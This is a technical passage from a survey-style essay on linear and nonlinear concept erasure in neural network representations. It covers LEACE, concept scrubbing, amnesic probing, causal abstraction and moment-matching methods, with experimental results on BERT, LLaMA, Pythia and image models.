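Increasing k tenfold multiplies the nonlinear requirement by about 9 and the linear lower bound by about 43. These numbers are useful only for comparing growth. With k = 10 and an error of 0.5, the random construction in the proof actually needs nearly 30,000 dimensions. But the theorem requires probes to work for every combination of k features. In a typical combination, some of the interference cancels, so a model needs far fewer dimensions if occasional errors are acceptable.

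A model that is short of dimensions can activate fewer features at once, read features with more noise, or decode them nonlinearly. Nonlinear decoding saves the most space, but a single neuron cannot achieve that saving. Garg and colleagues show that, for features that are either on or off, the lower bound still holds if the decoder adds a constant to its weighted sum and applies an increasing activation function. The model would therefore need further computation to decode its features, which may be one of several reasons why networks tend to store features linearly.

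Linear erasure can still work when a model has more features than dimensions. As long as the representation is a sum of feature vectors, an affine edit can remove any one of them, although interference means the edit also affects other features. Erasure becomes harder if the model stops building its representations as sums.

### Four ways to resist a linear edit

A feature is linearly hard to edit if no linear erasure can stop the network from using it without damaging other features. This can happen in four ways:

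- A hidden feature gives linear probes no advantage over a constant guess, so linear erasure finds nothing to remove, but the network reads the feature nonlinearly.
- A half-hidden feature has a linear trace that erasure removes and a nonlinear trace that the network continues to use.
- An entangled feature shares its directions with other features, so removing it damages them.
- A recomputed feature disappears from the vectors at one layer, but later layers rebuild it from information that the edit left in place.

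One feature can fit several of these descriptions. All of them concern features that the network uses, so nonlinear leakage alone doesn't make a feature hard to edit linearly. If a large classifier can recover gender from an edited vector but no part of the network does so, the edit has succeeded in controlling the network. It may still have failed to protect privacy, since somebody else could train the classifier.

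Entanglement is common because concepts often correlate with information worth keeping. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies vectors that image models compute from chest X-rays. The vectors are supposed to help diagnose pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) without revealing whether the patient has a chest tube, which is evidence of treatment. In the data, 88% of images with a tube show pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without.

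Suppose a linear score for pneumothorax averages one unit higher for images that show the condition, whether or not they also show a tube. Linear guardedness requires images with and without tubes to have the same average score. Because pneumothorax appears in 88% of images with tubes and 11% of images without, guardedness has to lower the scores of images with tubes by 0.88 − 0.11 = 0.77 units relative to images without tubes that have the same diagnosis. An image with both a tube and pneumothorax then scores on average only 0.23 units higher than an image with neither. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can also use the shift to infer whether the image shows a tube.

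He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable. If a yes/no task label and a yes/no concept are correlated, linearly guarded vectors cannot both keep a linear signal about the task and linearly guard the concept among examples with the same task label. This applies even to SPLINCE, which preserves the covariance with the task. In the X-ray experiment, classifiers applied after LEACE could still detect chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

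He and colleagues propose a variant of LEACE that removes the difference between the concept's class means within each task group. It restored most of the diagnostic performance that linear classifiers had lost, while keeping leakage within each diagnosis close to LEACE's level. But the edited vectors no longer guard the concept overall, since the diagnosis itself predicts a tube. Whether the chest tube is hard to edit therefore depends on whether the aim is to prevent all linear prediction of it or only prediction beyond what is possible from the diagnosis.

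### A feature stored in magnitude

Suppose a representation is a single number x. In class 0, x is equally likely to be −1 or 1, and in class 1 it is equally likely to be −3 or 3. The mean of x is zero in both classes, so x already linearly guards the class and LEACE changes nothing. Yet the rule "guess class 1 if |x| is above 2" is always right. The class is a hidden feature for any network that uses this rule.

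A single ordinary layer can apply the rule. One neuron computes max(0, x − 2) and another computes max(0, −x − 2). Their sum is 1 if x is −3 or 3 and 0 if x is −1 or 1, so a linear classifier can read the class from the layer's output. The guarantee fails even for the first neuron alone, because its average output is 0 in class 0 and 0.5 in class 1.

An affine edit of x has the form px + c. If p is zero, every input gets the same value, which removes the class along with everything else x encodes. If p is not zero, the edit is reversible, so all the information about the class remains. So if the sign of x encodes a second feature, such as whether a noun is plural, no affine edit can remove the class and keep that feature. A nonlinear edit could do this by replacing x with its sign.

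Halving x would stop a frozen layer that uses the threshold of 2 from detecting the feature, since −3 and 3 become −1.5 and 1.5. This might be enough to control that one layer, but it isn't erasure, because a newly trained layer would use a threshold of 1.

Adding a second coordinate y that equals 0 in class 0 and 1 in class 1 makes the class readable from y as well as from the magnitude of x. Before the edit, a linear probe is always right. LEACE sets y to its mean and leaves x unchanged, because x has no covariance with the class. Afterwards, linear probes do no better than a constant prediction, but the magnitude rule works as well as before.

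### The exclusive-or of two bits

Suppose a representation contains two independent bits, u and v, each equally likely to be 0 or 1 and each in its own coordinate. The concept Z is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they agree. Class 0 consists of the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), and class 1 consists of (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both classes have mean (0.5, 0.5), so Z is hidden from linear probes, even though both bits are linearly accessible.

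An affine edit can remove Z only by deleting u, v or both. If it keeps any weighted sum in which both bits have nonzero weights, the values of that sum reveal Z. For example, u + v is 1 exactly when the bits differ. A nonlinear edit can't preserve both bits and erase Z either, because Z is their exclusive-or and anyone who knows u and v can work it out. In the magnitude example, by contrast, the obstacle was the restriction to affine edits.

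A layer can compute Z from the two bits as

$\max(0,\, u + v) - 2\max(0,\, u + v - 1)$.

When a layer computes Z from the bits u and v and writes the result to the residual stream as a new coordinate, it adds no information about Z but makes the existing information linearly accessible. LEACE can erase that coordinate without changing u or v, but the next layer can then compute Z again from those bits, which makes Z a recomputed feature. Concept scrubbing would erase the new copy too, although a layer could still use Z internally before the next edit.

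A vector that contains no information about Z by itself can still help to reveal it. He et al. consider a vector that stores only the exclusive-or of Z and another random bit W. The vector is independent of Z, but anyone who also knows W can recover Z. In a transformer, W could be stored at a different token, and attention could combine the two.

Whether a concept looks like an exclusive-or depends on which features one starts with. Lee and colleagues cite experiments on a small transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes told black discs from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but told the current player's discs from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. A disc's colour is the exclusive-or of whose disc it is and whose turn it is, and the network linearly represents whose disc it is, which is more useful than colour for choosing a move. Lee and colleagues conclude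 that claims about linearity are well defined only for a particular model, layer, feature definition and dataset. Claims that a feature is hard to edit are also well defined only when these four things are specified.

There may be principled ways to choose the features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses a version of the linear representation hypothesis that assumes only a few features are active at once. If these features occur in rich enough combinations, any other efficient set of features must use at least twice as many to describe some input. This might be a reason to treat u and v as the features and Z as derived, but only where the model represents its inputs as sparse sums.

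### The non-linear representation dilemma

Linear probes miss features like these, but allowing any decoder makes the idea of a stored feature almost empty. Research on causal abstraction illustrates the problem. Causal abstraction tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. Researchers pick a variable in the algorithm and look for the part of the network's hidden state that corresponds to it. They then replace that part with its value from a different input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

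The relevant part of the hidden state doesn't have to be a group of neurons. Researchers can apply an invertible function called an alignment map, make the replacement in the new coordinates, and map the result back. If the alignment map is linear, they are looking for a subspace, as in linear erasure.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any invertible function, nearly any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that one can enumerate the possible inputs, that different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer, that some hidden state at each layer leads to each possible output, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables. An unrestricted map can then identify the input from the hidden state, compute what the algorithm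 would do, and supply a hidden state that produces the matching answer, so the match can come from the map's computation rather than the network's.

In practice this can happen even with networks that don't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. With a nonlinear alignment map, they matched an algorithm for this task perfectly to models with random weights. They could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models, which never learned the task. For the largest model, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect results throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own progress much more closely.

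This suggests that linear maps are more informative here, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify that intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task. In another experiment, the nonlinear maps generalized well to unseen sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with names that were not in the training data. Testing on new kinds of input can therefore expose some false matches.

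Restricting a decoder to linear functions can make it miss features the network uses, but without any restriction it can find features the network doesn't use. Erasure has the same problem. If different texts produce different vectors, then for any property of a text, some function recovers it from the vector, even whether the number of letters is prime. A definition of "hard to edit" that allowed every such function would include countless properties that play no part in the network's behaviour.

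### Limiting the decoder to what the network can compute

A useful definition therefore needs to limit the decoder, and that limit can be based on the network's own components. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argue in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) that a probe should have the same architecture as the component that takes the representation as input. The final layer of a language model computes linear scores, so a linear probe is appropriate there. Earlier representations feed into attention heads and nonlinear layers, so probes for them should resemble those components.

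Pimentel and colleagues tested this on syntax trees, which show which words in a sentence depend on which others. They trained a probe on BERT's representations that scores each pair of tokens as an attention head does, by multiplying a linear function of one token's representation by a linear function of the other's. The probe extracted 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits of information about the tree of an average English sentence. A more restricted probe, which had to use the same linear function for both tokens, extracted only 23 bits. Earlier work had used probes similar to the restricted one, and so had apparently underestimated how much of this information BERT's attention heads could extract.

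Such a head can use both toy concepts even when they are linearly guarded at its input. When a token attends to itself, the score can be x times x, which is 1 in class 0 and 9 in class 1. If the two bits take the values −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, the score can be u times v, which is 1 if they agree and −1 if they differ.

But a component may not use all the information it could. Pimentel and colleagues examined the attention heads that BERT had learned and found that no single head produced weights closely resembling syntax trees, although several heads may do so together. A matching probe gives only an upper limit on what a component uses, and showing what it does use still requires an intervention such as amnesic probing.

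The test also depends on how much of the network counts as the reader. One neuron is too little, since two neurons can compute a magnitude that neither can compute alone. A newly trained probe as deep as the rest of the network is too much, because it can learn to solve the task itself, and the dilemma returns. A single layer is a reasonable compromise, because every use of a vector begins in a layer that reads it. If the network builds a concept over several layers, repeating the test at each layer should detect the concept once one more layer is enough to compute it.

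For a frozen network, only the functions its current weights compute matter. If developers intend to retrain the network after the edit, they have to consider everything the layer could learn to compute.

Linear decoders remain a useful first test, partly because they are unlikely to give misleading results. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causally relevant variable nonlinearly, although smaller trained networks had done so. It also notes that some neuroscientists consider linear maps between brains and models too permissive, while others consider them too restrictive. Matching the decoder to the next layer avoids this general dispute by testing a particular network, and the result can change with the network's design.

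## What linear erasure does to working language models

Amnesic probing erases a concept from a network's representations at one layer, runs the remaining layers as usual, and measures how much the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced it in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) to study how BERT predicts words. They added two controls to check that a drop in accuracy does not come just from damaging other information.

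The first control removes as many random directions as the erasure did. If this does as much damage, the experiment gives no evidence that the network used the concept. The second control attaches the correct label to each edited vector and retrains the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing label is enough to explain the damage. If it doesn't, the edit removed other information too.

A linear probe correctly identified whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. But erasing this information from BERT's last layer left word prediction accuracy at 94%, so the output layer did not depend on it. Across six grammatical properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the damage from erasure.

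When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from BERT, its accuracy at predicting hidden words fell from 57% to 33%. It fell only to 55% when they removed random directions instead. The damage was greatest for function words. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT now predicted "rotate" instead of "and".

These experiments used INLP, which removes hundreds of directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments with more precise methods in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent when the word to predict is visible in the input. Its accuracy without any edit is 94.1%.

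| Erased property | INLP | Random control for INLP | LEACE | Random control for LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role (41 labels) | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Fine part of speech (45 labels) | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Coarse part of speech (12 labels) | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

In the first two rows, INLP did less damage than removing random directions, so it provides no evidence that BERT used these properties. LEACE does provide evidence that BERT used them, but the effect is much smaller. When the researchers added the correct labels back, accuracy rose to about 97% for all three properties after LEACE, but only to 87% for grammatical role after INLP. (Accuracy can exceed the original 94% because the output layer was retrained with extra information.) Much of the dependence that INLP seemed to reveal therefore came from damage to other information.

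The choice of method also affects which layer seems important. In *LEACE*'s version of the experiment, erasing part of speech from a single layer of BERT had little effect before layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11. With INLP, the effect peaked at layer 6.

Erasing information from an early layer may have little effect even if the information matters, because later layers may recompute it. Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one layer and then trained new probes on the layers above. When they erased it from one of the first seven layers and the words were visible, the new probes were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. When they erased it from a later layer, the probes were 17 to 46 points less accurate.

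### Erasing a concept at every layer

Concept scrubbing makes it harder for a network to rebuild a concept by erasing the concept at every layer. The procedure in *LEACE* is:

1. Run labelled text through the network up to the input of the first layer, and fit a LEACE edit to these vectors and their labels.
2. Apply the edit to the vectors.
3. Run the edited vectors through the layer to produce the next layer's input.
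4. Fit a new edit to that input, apply it, and continue until the last layer.

This produces one affine edit per layer, and the scrubbed network applies all of them whenever it processes text. Fitting all the edits on the original network and then switching them on together would be simpler, but the later edits might remove the wrong directions.

The earlier example of a half-hidden feature shows how this can happen. The class appears both in the magnitude of x (1 or 3) and in a coordinate y (0 or 1). Suppose the next layer computes the class from the magnitude of x and writes it to a new coordinate w. In the original network, y and w are always equal, so an edit fitted to that network removes only the direction (1, 1), along which they vary together.

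But once the first edit has set y to 0.5, only w varies. The vectors (y, w) are then (0.5, 0) in one class and (0.5, 1) in the other, and the old edit turns them into (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). A linear probe can still separate the classes perfectly. An edit fitted to the vectors as they are after the first edit sets w to 0.5, so both classes become (0.5, 0.5) and the probe can no longer separate them.

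Fitting in order required up to 500 gigabytes in these experiments to store the vectors between steps. Recomputing the vectors from the start for each layer avoids this storage, but the computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

### Scrubbing part of speech

*LEACE* scrubbed part-of-speech information from Meta's LLaMA models and EleutherAI's Pythia models. It measured the damage in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, where lower is better. The baseline is a unigram model, which ignores context and uses each token's overall frequency as its probability.

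| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Unigram model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

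LEACE raised LLaMA 7B's loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, and SAL raised it to 3.24, while erasing random directions made no difference. With LEACE, the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave each correct byte fell from 62% to 30%. Pythia 12B's loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20 with LEACE and 4.69 with SAL, compared with 0.63 for random erasure.

After SAL, all seven models did worse than a unigram model, and so did three of the four Pythia models after LEACE. Losing part-of-speech information can't explain this by itself, because a model with no information about the context could still match the unigram score by predicting each token's frequency. To do worse, a model has to give high probabilities to the wrong tokens. This probably happens because the frozen layers received nothing like the scrubbed vectors in training and process them badly.

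The increase in bits per byte therefore reflects both the loss of part-of-speech information and general disruption. *LEACE* makes a similar point about SAL, which on its own would have led to an overestimate of the importance of part of speech. The LEACE method could also lead to an overestimate, though a smaller one.

Random erasure is too weak a control to separate the two effects. It removes as many directions as LEACE does, fewer than 20 of the 4,096 dimensions in LLaMA 7B, and so few random directions contain only a small share of the variation in the vectors. The directions that distinguish nouns from verbs probably contain much more. A fairer control would remove as much variation as LEACE does.

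The LLaMA results are easier to interpret because these models still predicted text much better than a unigram model after LEACE. They lost between 47% and 59% of their advantage over it. If they had mostly relied on a nonlinear trace of part of speech, removing the linear trace should have done less damage, so they probably depended heavily on the linear one.

However, the experiment doesn't rule out that a nonlinear trace remained, or that the models used it. A model could get some of its information about part of speech from a nonlinear trace and still perform much worse when the linear one is erased. There is some informal evidence of such use in ESM-2, a transformer trained on protein sequences. In a comment on a post about concept erasure by the research group d_model, a reader reported erasing the differences in means between types of local protein structure from the model. A further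 edit, which also targeted the shape of each class, lowered the likelihood of the correct amino acids by 2%. This suggests that ESM-2 was still using nonlinear information, although the effect is small and the second edit may have done unrelated damage.

Part of speech is also an unusual concept because it is relevant to predicting almost every word, so training strongly favours making it easy for every layer to read. Models may store rarer or more specialized concepts differently. *LEACE* calls for experiments on much narrower concepts, with behavioural measures of whether scrubbing changes a network as expected.

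### Recovering a concept from a classifier's choices

Even after a successful linear erasure, there are ways to use the concept, such as stacking a second classifier on the outputs of a first. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* argues that erasing a concept just before a language model's output layer need not stop the model from using it, because choosing the highest-scoring word is a nonlinear step. Researchers had previously argued that it must, because the output layer is linear.

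In the earlier example of four clusters, opposite clusters belong to the same gender. Suppose the clusters are at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and four words have these points as their weight vectors, in that order. A vector at (1, 1) then gives the words scores of 2, 0, −2 and 0, so the first word scores highest. Each of the other clusters likewise gives its own word the highest score, so a second classifier can determine gender from the highest-scoring word alone.

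The paper proves that this works whenever linear boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one value of the concept. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so it has plenty of boundaries. When it generates text, it also takes each chosen token back in as input, so the whole network can act as the second classifier.

This is a statement about what is possible. The researchers trained their classifiers to leak gender from BERT's vectors. An ordinary output layer is not trained to do this, but it may still leak some of the concept because the words it predicts are related to it.

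### Leakage within each task class

A guarded concept can also remain readable among examples with the same task label. He and colleagues explain this using an identity for covariances. Let W be a yes/no task label and Z a yes/no concept. Then

$\mathrm{Cov}(X, Z) = (1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 + q(1-q)(\rho_1 - \rho_0)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$.

Here q is the share of examples with W = 1. For examples with W = w, $c_w$ is the covariance of X with Z, $\rho_w$ is the share that have the concept, and $\mu_w$ is the mean vector.

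LEACE makes the left side zero. If W and Z are correlated and the two task classes still have different means, the last term is nonzero, so at least one of the covariances $c_0$ and $c_1$ must be nonzero to cancel it. A linear probe can then detect the concept within the corresponding task class.

Leakage is also possible if W and Z are independent, because $c_0$ and $c_1$ can cancel. Suppose that among surgeons, women's vectors extend further than men's in some direction, and among nurses they extend less far by the same amount. If the two professions are equally common, the overall covariance is zero and LEACE does not remove the direction. A layer that responds only to text about surgeons can still use it to distinguish women from men.

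He and colleagues measured this kind of leakage in the chest X-ray data described earlier, where W is a collapsed lung and Z is a chest tube. They used RAD-DINO, an image model for chest X-rays, to compute vectors for 19,237 images. They fitted LEACE on one group of patients, trained classifiers on a second group to detect tubes, and tested them on a third. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random image with a tube above a random image without one. Random guessing scores 0.5.

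On the data used for fitting, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 after LEACE, as the theorem guarantees. On new patients, the better of a linear classifier and a small neural network reached 0.804. This is below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone, so someone who compared only these two scores would conclude that the vectors reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis.

But among patients with the same diagnosis, where the classifiers could not use the diagnosis as a clue, they still reached 0.771, compared with 0.870 before erasure. A linear classifier reached only 0.606, so much of the remaining information that the neural network found was nonlinear. Part of the linear leakage came from estimation error. When He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the same vectors they then attacked, a linear classifier scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups.

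The pattern was stronger in photographs of faces. He and colleagues tested 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, with four image models. After LEACE, a linear classifier that didn't know the task label scored between 0.538 and 0.554 on average. Within each task class, the best classifiers scored between 0.860 and 0.900 and kept at least 91.5% of their earlier advantage over chance.

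Nonlinear classifiers also lost less information about the task. In the X-ray experiment, LEACE reduced a linear classifier's AUROC for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731, while a small neural network's fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. Erasure provided much less protection with the neural network.

The researchers trained these classifiers on the edited vectors, whereas the layers of a scrubbed LLaMA model had to work with weights learned before the edit. This may be why linear erasure barely affected the neural network classifiers but severely damaged the language models. This difference also suggests that a language model could recover much of its performance if developers continued to train it after scrubbing.

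### Tests on narrower concepts

Since 2025, researchers have applied LEACE to several narrower concepts. The experiment by Holstege and colleagues on gender stereotypes in Llama models, described earlier, is among the more informative because it measured the models' choice of pronouns. But they edited the last layer, where the theorem applies most directly.

*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) erased negation, sentiment and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) at each of the 12 layers of BERT, an old model. Its control removed random directions with a matched amount of energy, which addresses the weakness of the control used for scrubbing. Erasing negation at layer 6 reduced accuracy on a behavioural test from 59% to 45.7%. The edits passed 8 of 11 checks of whether they specifically affected the intended concept.

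The same study measured the distance between the vectors of paired inputs that differ only slightly. Erasing negation shrank this distance by 3% at layer 6 and 10% at layer 11, while the random control had almost no effect. The erased direction therefore accounted for only a small part of the difference between the paired vectors. The rest may be nonlinear information about negation, or it may reflect the different words in each pair.

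Other studies measured the effects of erasure only with probes. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) tested LEACE on seven concepts in three language models by training new linear probes on the edited vectors, but it did not have the models generate text after the erasure. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) also measured the effect on a different quantity in later layers. It erased a measure of galaxies' spatial extent after the first block of a transformer. Linear probes could predict 90% of the variation in spatial extent before the erasure and none afterward. At the end of the network, a probe could predict 86.5% of the variation in redshift, down from 91.8% without the erasure, compared with 90.8% after a control edit. The network had evidently used spatial extent to compute something related to redshift, but it could compute most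 of it without the linear signal.

For some concepts, it is unclear what a behavioural test should measure. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, estimates a concept's influence by comparing a model's predictions before and after LEACE. It does this only for disease detection, where a symptom can be absent. It treats erasure as ill-defined for concepts such as gender or occupation, which have no "absent" value. LEACE's guarantee doesn't require an absent value, but a vector halfway between "male" and "female" may not correspond to any real text, which would make the model's response hard to interpret.

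Two experiments with other linear methods show why probe results can't replace behavioural ones. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) found syntactic information in language models that linear probes could read. Adding a vector along a probe's direction didn't change behaviour at any strength, but replacing one sentence's hidden state with another's did. The models may use the information nonlinearly, or the probe's direction may have been the wrong one to edit, as it often is with INLP.

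*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) removed a subspace that linear probes had associated with harmful content. The share of safe responses on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 89% to 94%, even though one might expect the removal to make a model worse at recognizing such requests. The change is small and may be noise, but its direction would have been hard to predict from the probes' accuracy.

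How reliable linear edits are may also depend on the layer. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) compared methods by how completely they changed the target concept and how well they preserved other information. Every method showed a tradeoff between the two. Nonlinear methods were more reliable than linear ones in the early and middle layers of a language model, but not in the later layers. The most reliable methods also had the most consistent effects on behaviour. If this pattern holds more widely, successful edits at the last layer are weak evidence that linear erasure can control earlier layers.

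## Erasing information that linear methods leave behind

LEACE leaves a lot of nonlinear information about the erased concept in existing networks. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) applied LEACE to vectors from 13 language models with up to 27 billion parameters. On average over three concepts, a small neural network could still predict the erased concept about 18 percentage points more accurately than by always guessing the most common class. The remaining information matters for control only if the models use it. If future networks come to depend on it, developers will need edits that remove it.

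### Erasing in a kernel's feature space

One approach transforms the vectors and then erases linearly. A kernel function computes dot products between transformed vectors without computing the transformed vectors themselves, so linear methods can work in feature spaces with very many or even infinitely many dimensions. In 2022, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues built a kernel version of RLACE, and Shao and colleagues did the same for SAL.

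*LEACE* notes that edits fitted with one kernel did not generalize well to others. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain that this happens because linear erasure in a feature space only stops classifiers that are linear in those features. A classifier that combines the features nonlinearly may still succeed.

For example, if x is ±1 in one class and ±3 in the other, and the transformed features are x and x², the class means of x² are 1 and 9. Linear erasure in the feature space replaces x² with its mean, 5, and leaves x alone. No linear classifier can now use the two features, but squaring the first one recovers the class. The edited features also can't be converted back into a value of x to put into the network. For instance, no x has the features 3 and 5, because the square of 3 is 9.

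### Matching means and covariances

In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) extend the LEACE theorem to polynomial predictors. A polynomial predictor of degree N computes its scores from products of up to N entries of a vector. The averages of these products are called moments. Quirke and Belrose prove that if all moments up to order N are the same in every class, no polynomial predictor of degree N has a lower expected convex loss than the best constant predictor.

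The proof works as it does for linear predictors, because a polynomial's average score in each class depends only on that class's moments. The converse again holds for cross-entropy.

Matching successively higher moments can in principle block increasingly complex classifiers, but it soon becomes impractical because vectors with 4,096 entries have about 8.4 million distinct products of two entries and 11.5 billion products of three.

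Quadratic LEACE (QLEACE) covers the case N = 2, in which all classes need the same mean and the same covariance matrix. The theorem doesn't specify the shared mean and covariance, so QLEACE uses the ones that require the smallest mean squared change. Finding them is a problem in optimal transport, the study of how to turn one distribution into another with the least total change. Mathematicians had already solved this problem for Gaussian distributions. Their solution also works for other data, because giving any distribution a new mean and covariance requires at least as much change as it would for a Gaussian with the same starting mean and covariance, and an affine map achieves this minimum.

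For class i, with mean $m_i$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$, the edit is

$T_i(x) = \Sigma_i^{-1/2}\,(\Sigma_i^{1/2}\,\bar\Sigma\,\Sigma_i^{1/2})^{1/2}\,\Sigma_i^{-1/2}\,(x - m_i) + \bar m$.

Here $\bar m$ is the average of the class means, weighted by the class frequencies $p_i$, and $\bar\Sigma$ is the matrix that satisfies

$\bar\Sigma = \sum_i p_i\,(\bar\Sigma^{1/2}\,\Sigma_i\,\bar\Sigma^{1/2})^{1/2}$.

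In one dimension, the target standard deviation is the average of the classes' standard deviations, and the edit rescales each class to match it. If x is ±1 in one class and ±3 in the other, the target is 2, and both classes become ±2. This removes the class information but preserves the sign of x, which a single affine edit for all the data cannot do.

The drawback is that QLEACE has to know the label of every vector it edits, because $T_i$ differs between classes. Like Oracle LEACE, it can therefore add information about the label. Suppose a pixel can take any value from 0 to 10 in each of two equally common classes, with a mean of 5 in both and standard deviations of 1 and 3. QLEACE doubles the distances from the mean in the first class, so its possible values now run from −5 to 15. It shrinks them by a third in the second class, to a range of about 1.7 to 8.3. A value of 12 can now come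 only from the first class, whereas before the edit every possible value could come from either class.

Quirke and Belrose also tried two edits without this problem. The first, approximate label-free QLEACE, applies LEACE and then repeatedly deletes the direction in which some class's covariance differs most from the average. Because it applies the same edit to every input, it can't add information about the label, but it leaves some quadratic information behind. The second optimizes the pixel values directly so that the class means and covariances nearly match while the images stay close to the originals. This produces a set of edited images but no formula for editing new ones.

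### Training networks on erased images

Quirke and Belrose tested how much networks depend on these simple statistics by erasing the class from images and then training networks to classify them. They measured difficulty by the area under the learning curve, which plots validation loss against the number of training images. A larger area means the network needs more data to learn the task. The table shows this area for CIFAR-10 with normalized pixel values. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, such as ships.

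| Network | No edit | LEACE | Label-free QLEACE | Direct optimization | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feedforward network | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet (early convolutional network) | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 (modern convolutional network) | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 (vision transformer) | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

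LEACE made learning harder in all four networks, although the effect on ConvNeXt was within the variation between training runs. Quirke and Belrose found that LEACE consistently slowed learning and raised the final loss across their other datasets and network sizes. Making the networks wider than about 500 to 1,000 neurons didn't reduce these effects.

QLEACE made the task much harder for the simple feedforward network but reduced ConvNeXt's area to a third of the original. At first, the modern networks learned more slowly from the QLEACE images than from any others. After about 16 passes through the data, their loss suddenly fell, and they ended up with a lower loss than networks trained on unedited images. Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring. Swin also backfired, although its slow start kept its area above that for unedited images.

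QLEACE can also backfire with networks that aren't convolutional. The QLEACE images were harder for LeNet, a convolutional network, but the method backfired with every two- or three-layer feedforward network on another dataset, CIFARNet. The edit adds the information by treating each class differently, and whether a network learns to use it depends on the network and the data.

Label-free QLEACE avoids this, but in most cases it slowed learning less than LEACE alone, which is surprising because it includes LEACE as its first step. Quirke and Belrose suspected that removing the directions with the most uneven variance also makes images easier to learn from, but their test was inconclusive. They advise caution with all the quadratic methods and consider LEACE the reliable one.

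### Removing statistical dependence

Matching two moments still falls far short of stopping every nonlinear classifier, which requires the edited vector to be statistically independent of the concept. Akbari and colleagues pursue independence with Obliviator, which uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC transforms the vector and the label with kernels, then adds up the squared covariances between the two sets of transformed features. With suitable kernels, it is zero only if the vector and the label are independent.

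Kernelized erasure transforms the vectors and then edits them. Obliviator edits the vectors first and requires that no covariance appears when a kernel transforms the result, which is a much harder optimization problem. It works in rounds with two steps:

1. A small neural network, the encoder, learns to map the vectors to new ones that have low HSIC with the concept and high HSIC with the original vectors. If labels for a task such as profession are available, the encoder also learns to preserve dependence on those.
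2. The method looks for functions of the encoder's output that covary strongly with the information worth keeping and not at all with the concept. Their values are the input to the next round.

On three standard benchmarks, the best earlier nonlinear methods left classifiers 8 to 14 percentage points more accurate than guessing, while Obliviator brought their accuracy close to the guessing rate. It also preserved more information about professions in vectors from Llama 3.2 1B and DeepSeek 7B than in vectors from BERT or GPT-2. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to better disentangled representations in more capable models. If they are right, nonlinear erasure may destroy less useful information as models improve, though the evidence comes from only four models.

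HSIC must be estimated from a limited sample, and a sufficiently complicated function can appear to predict a label even when the two are independent. Akbari and colleagues therefore restrict the search to smooth functions and assume that any real dependence has a smooth structure. Obliviator may fail to detect dependence that lacks this structure.

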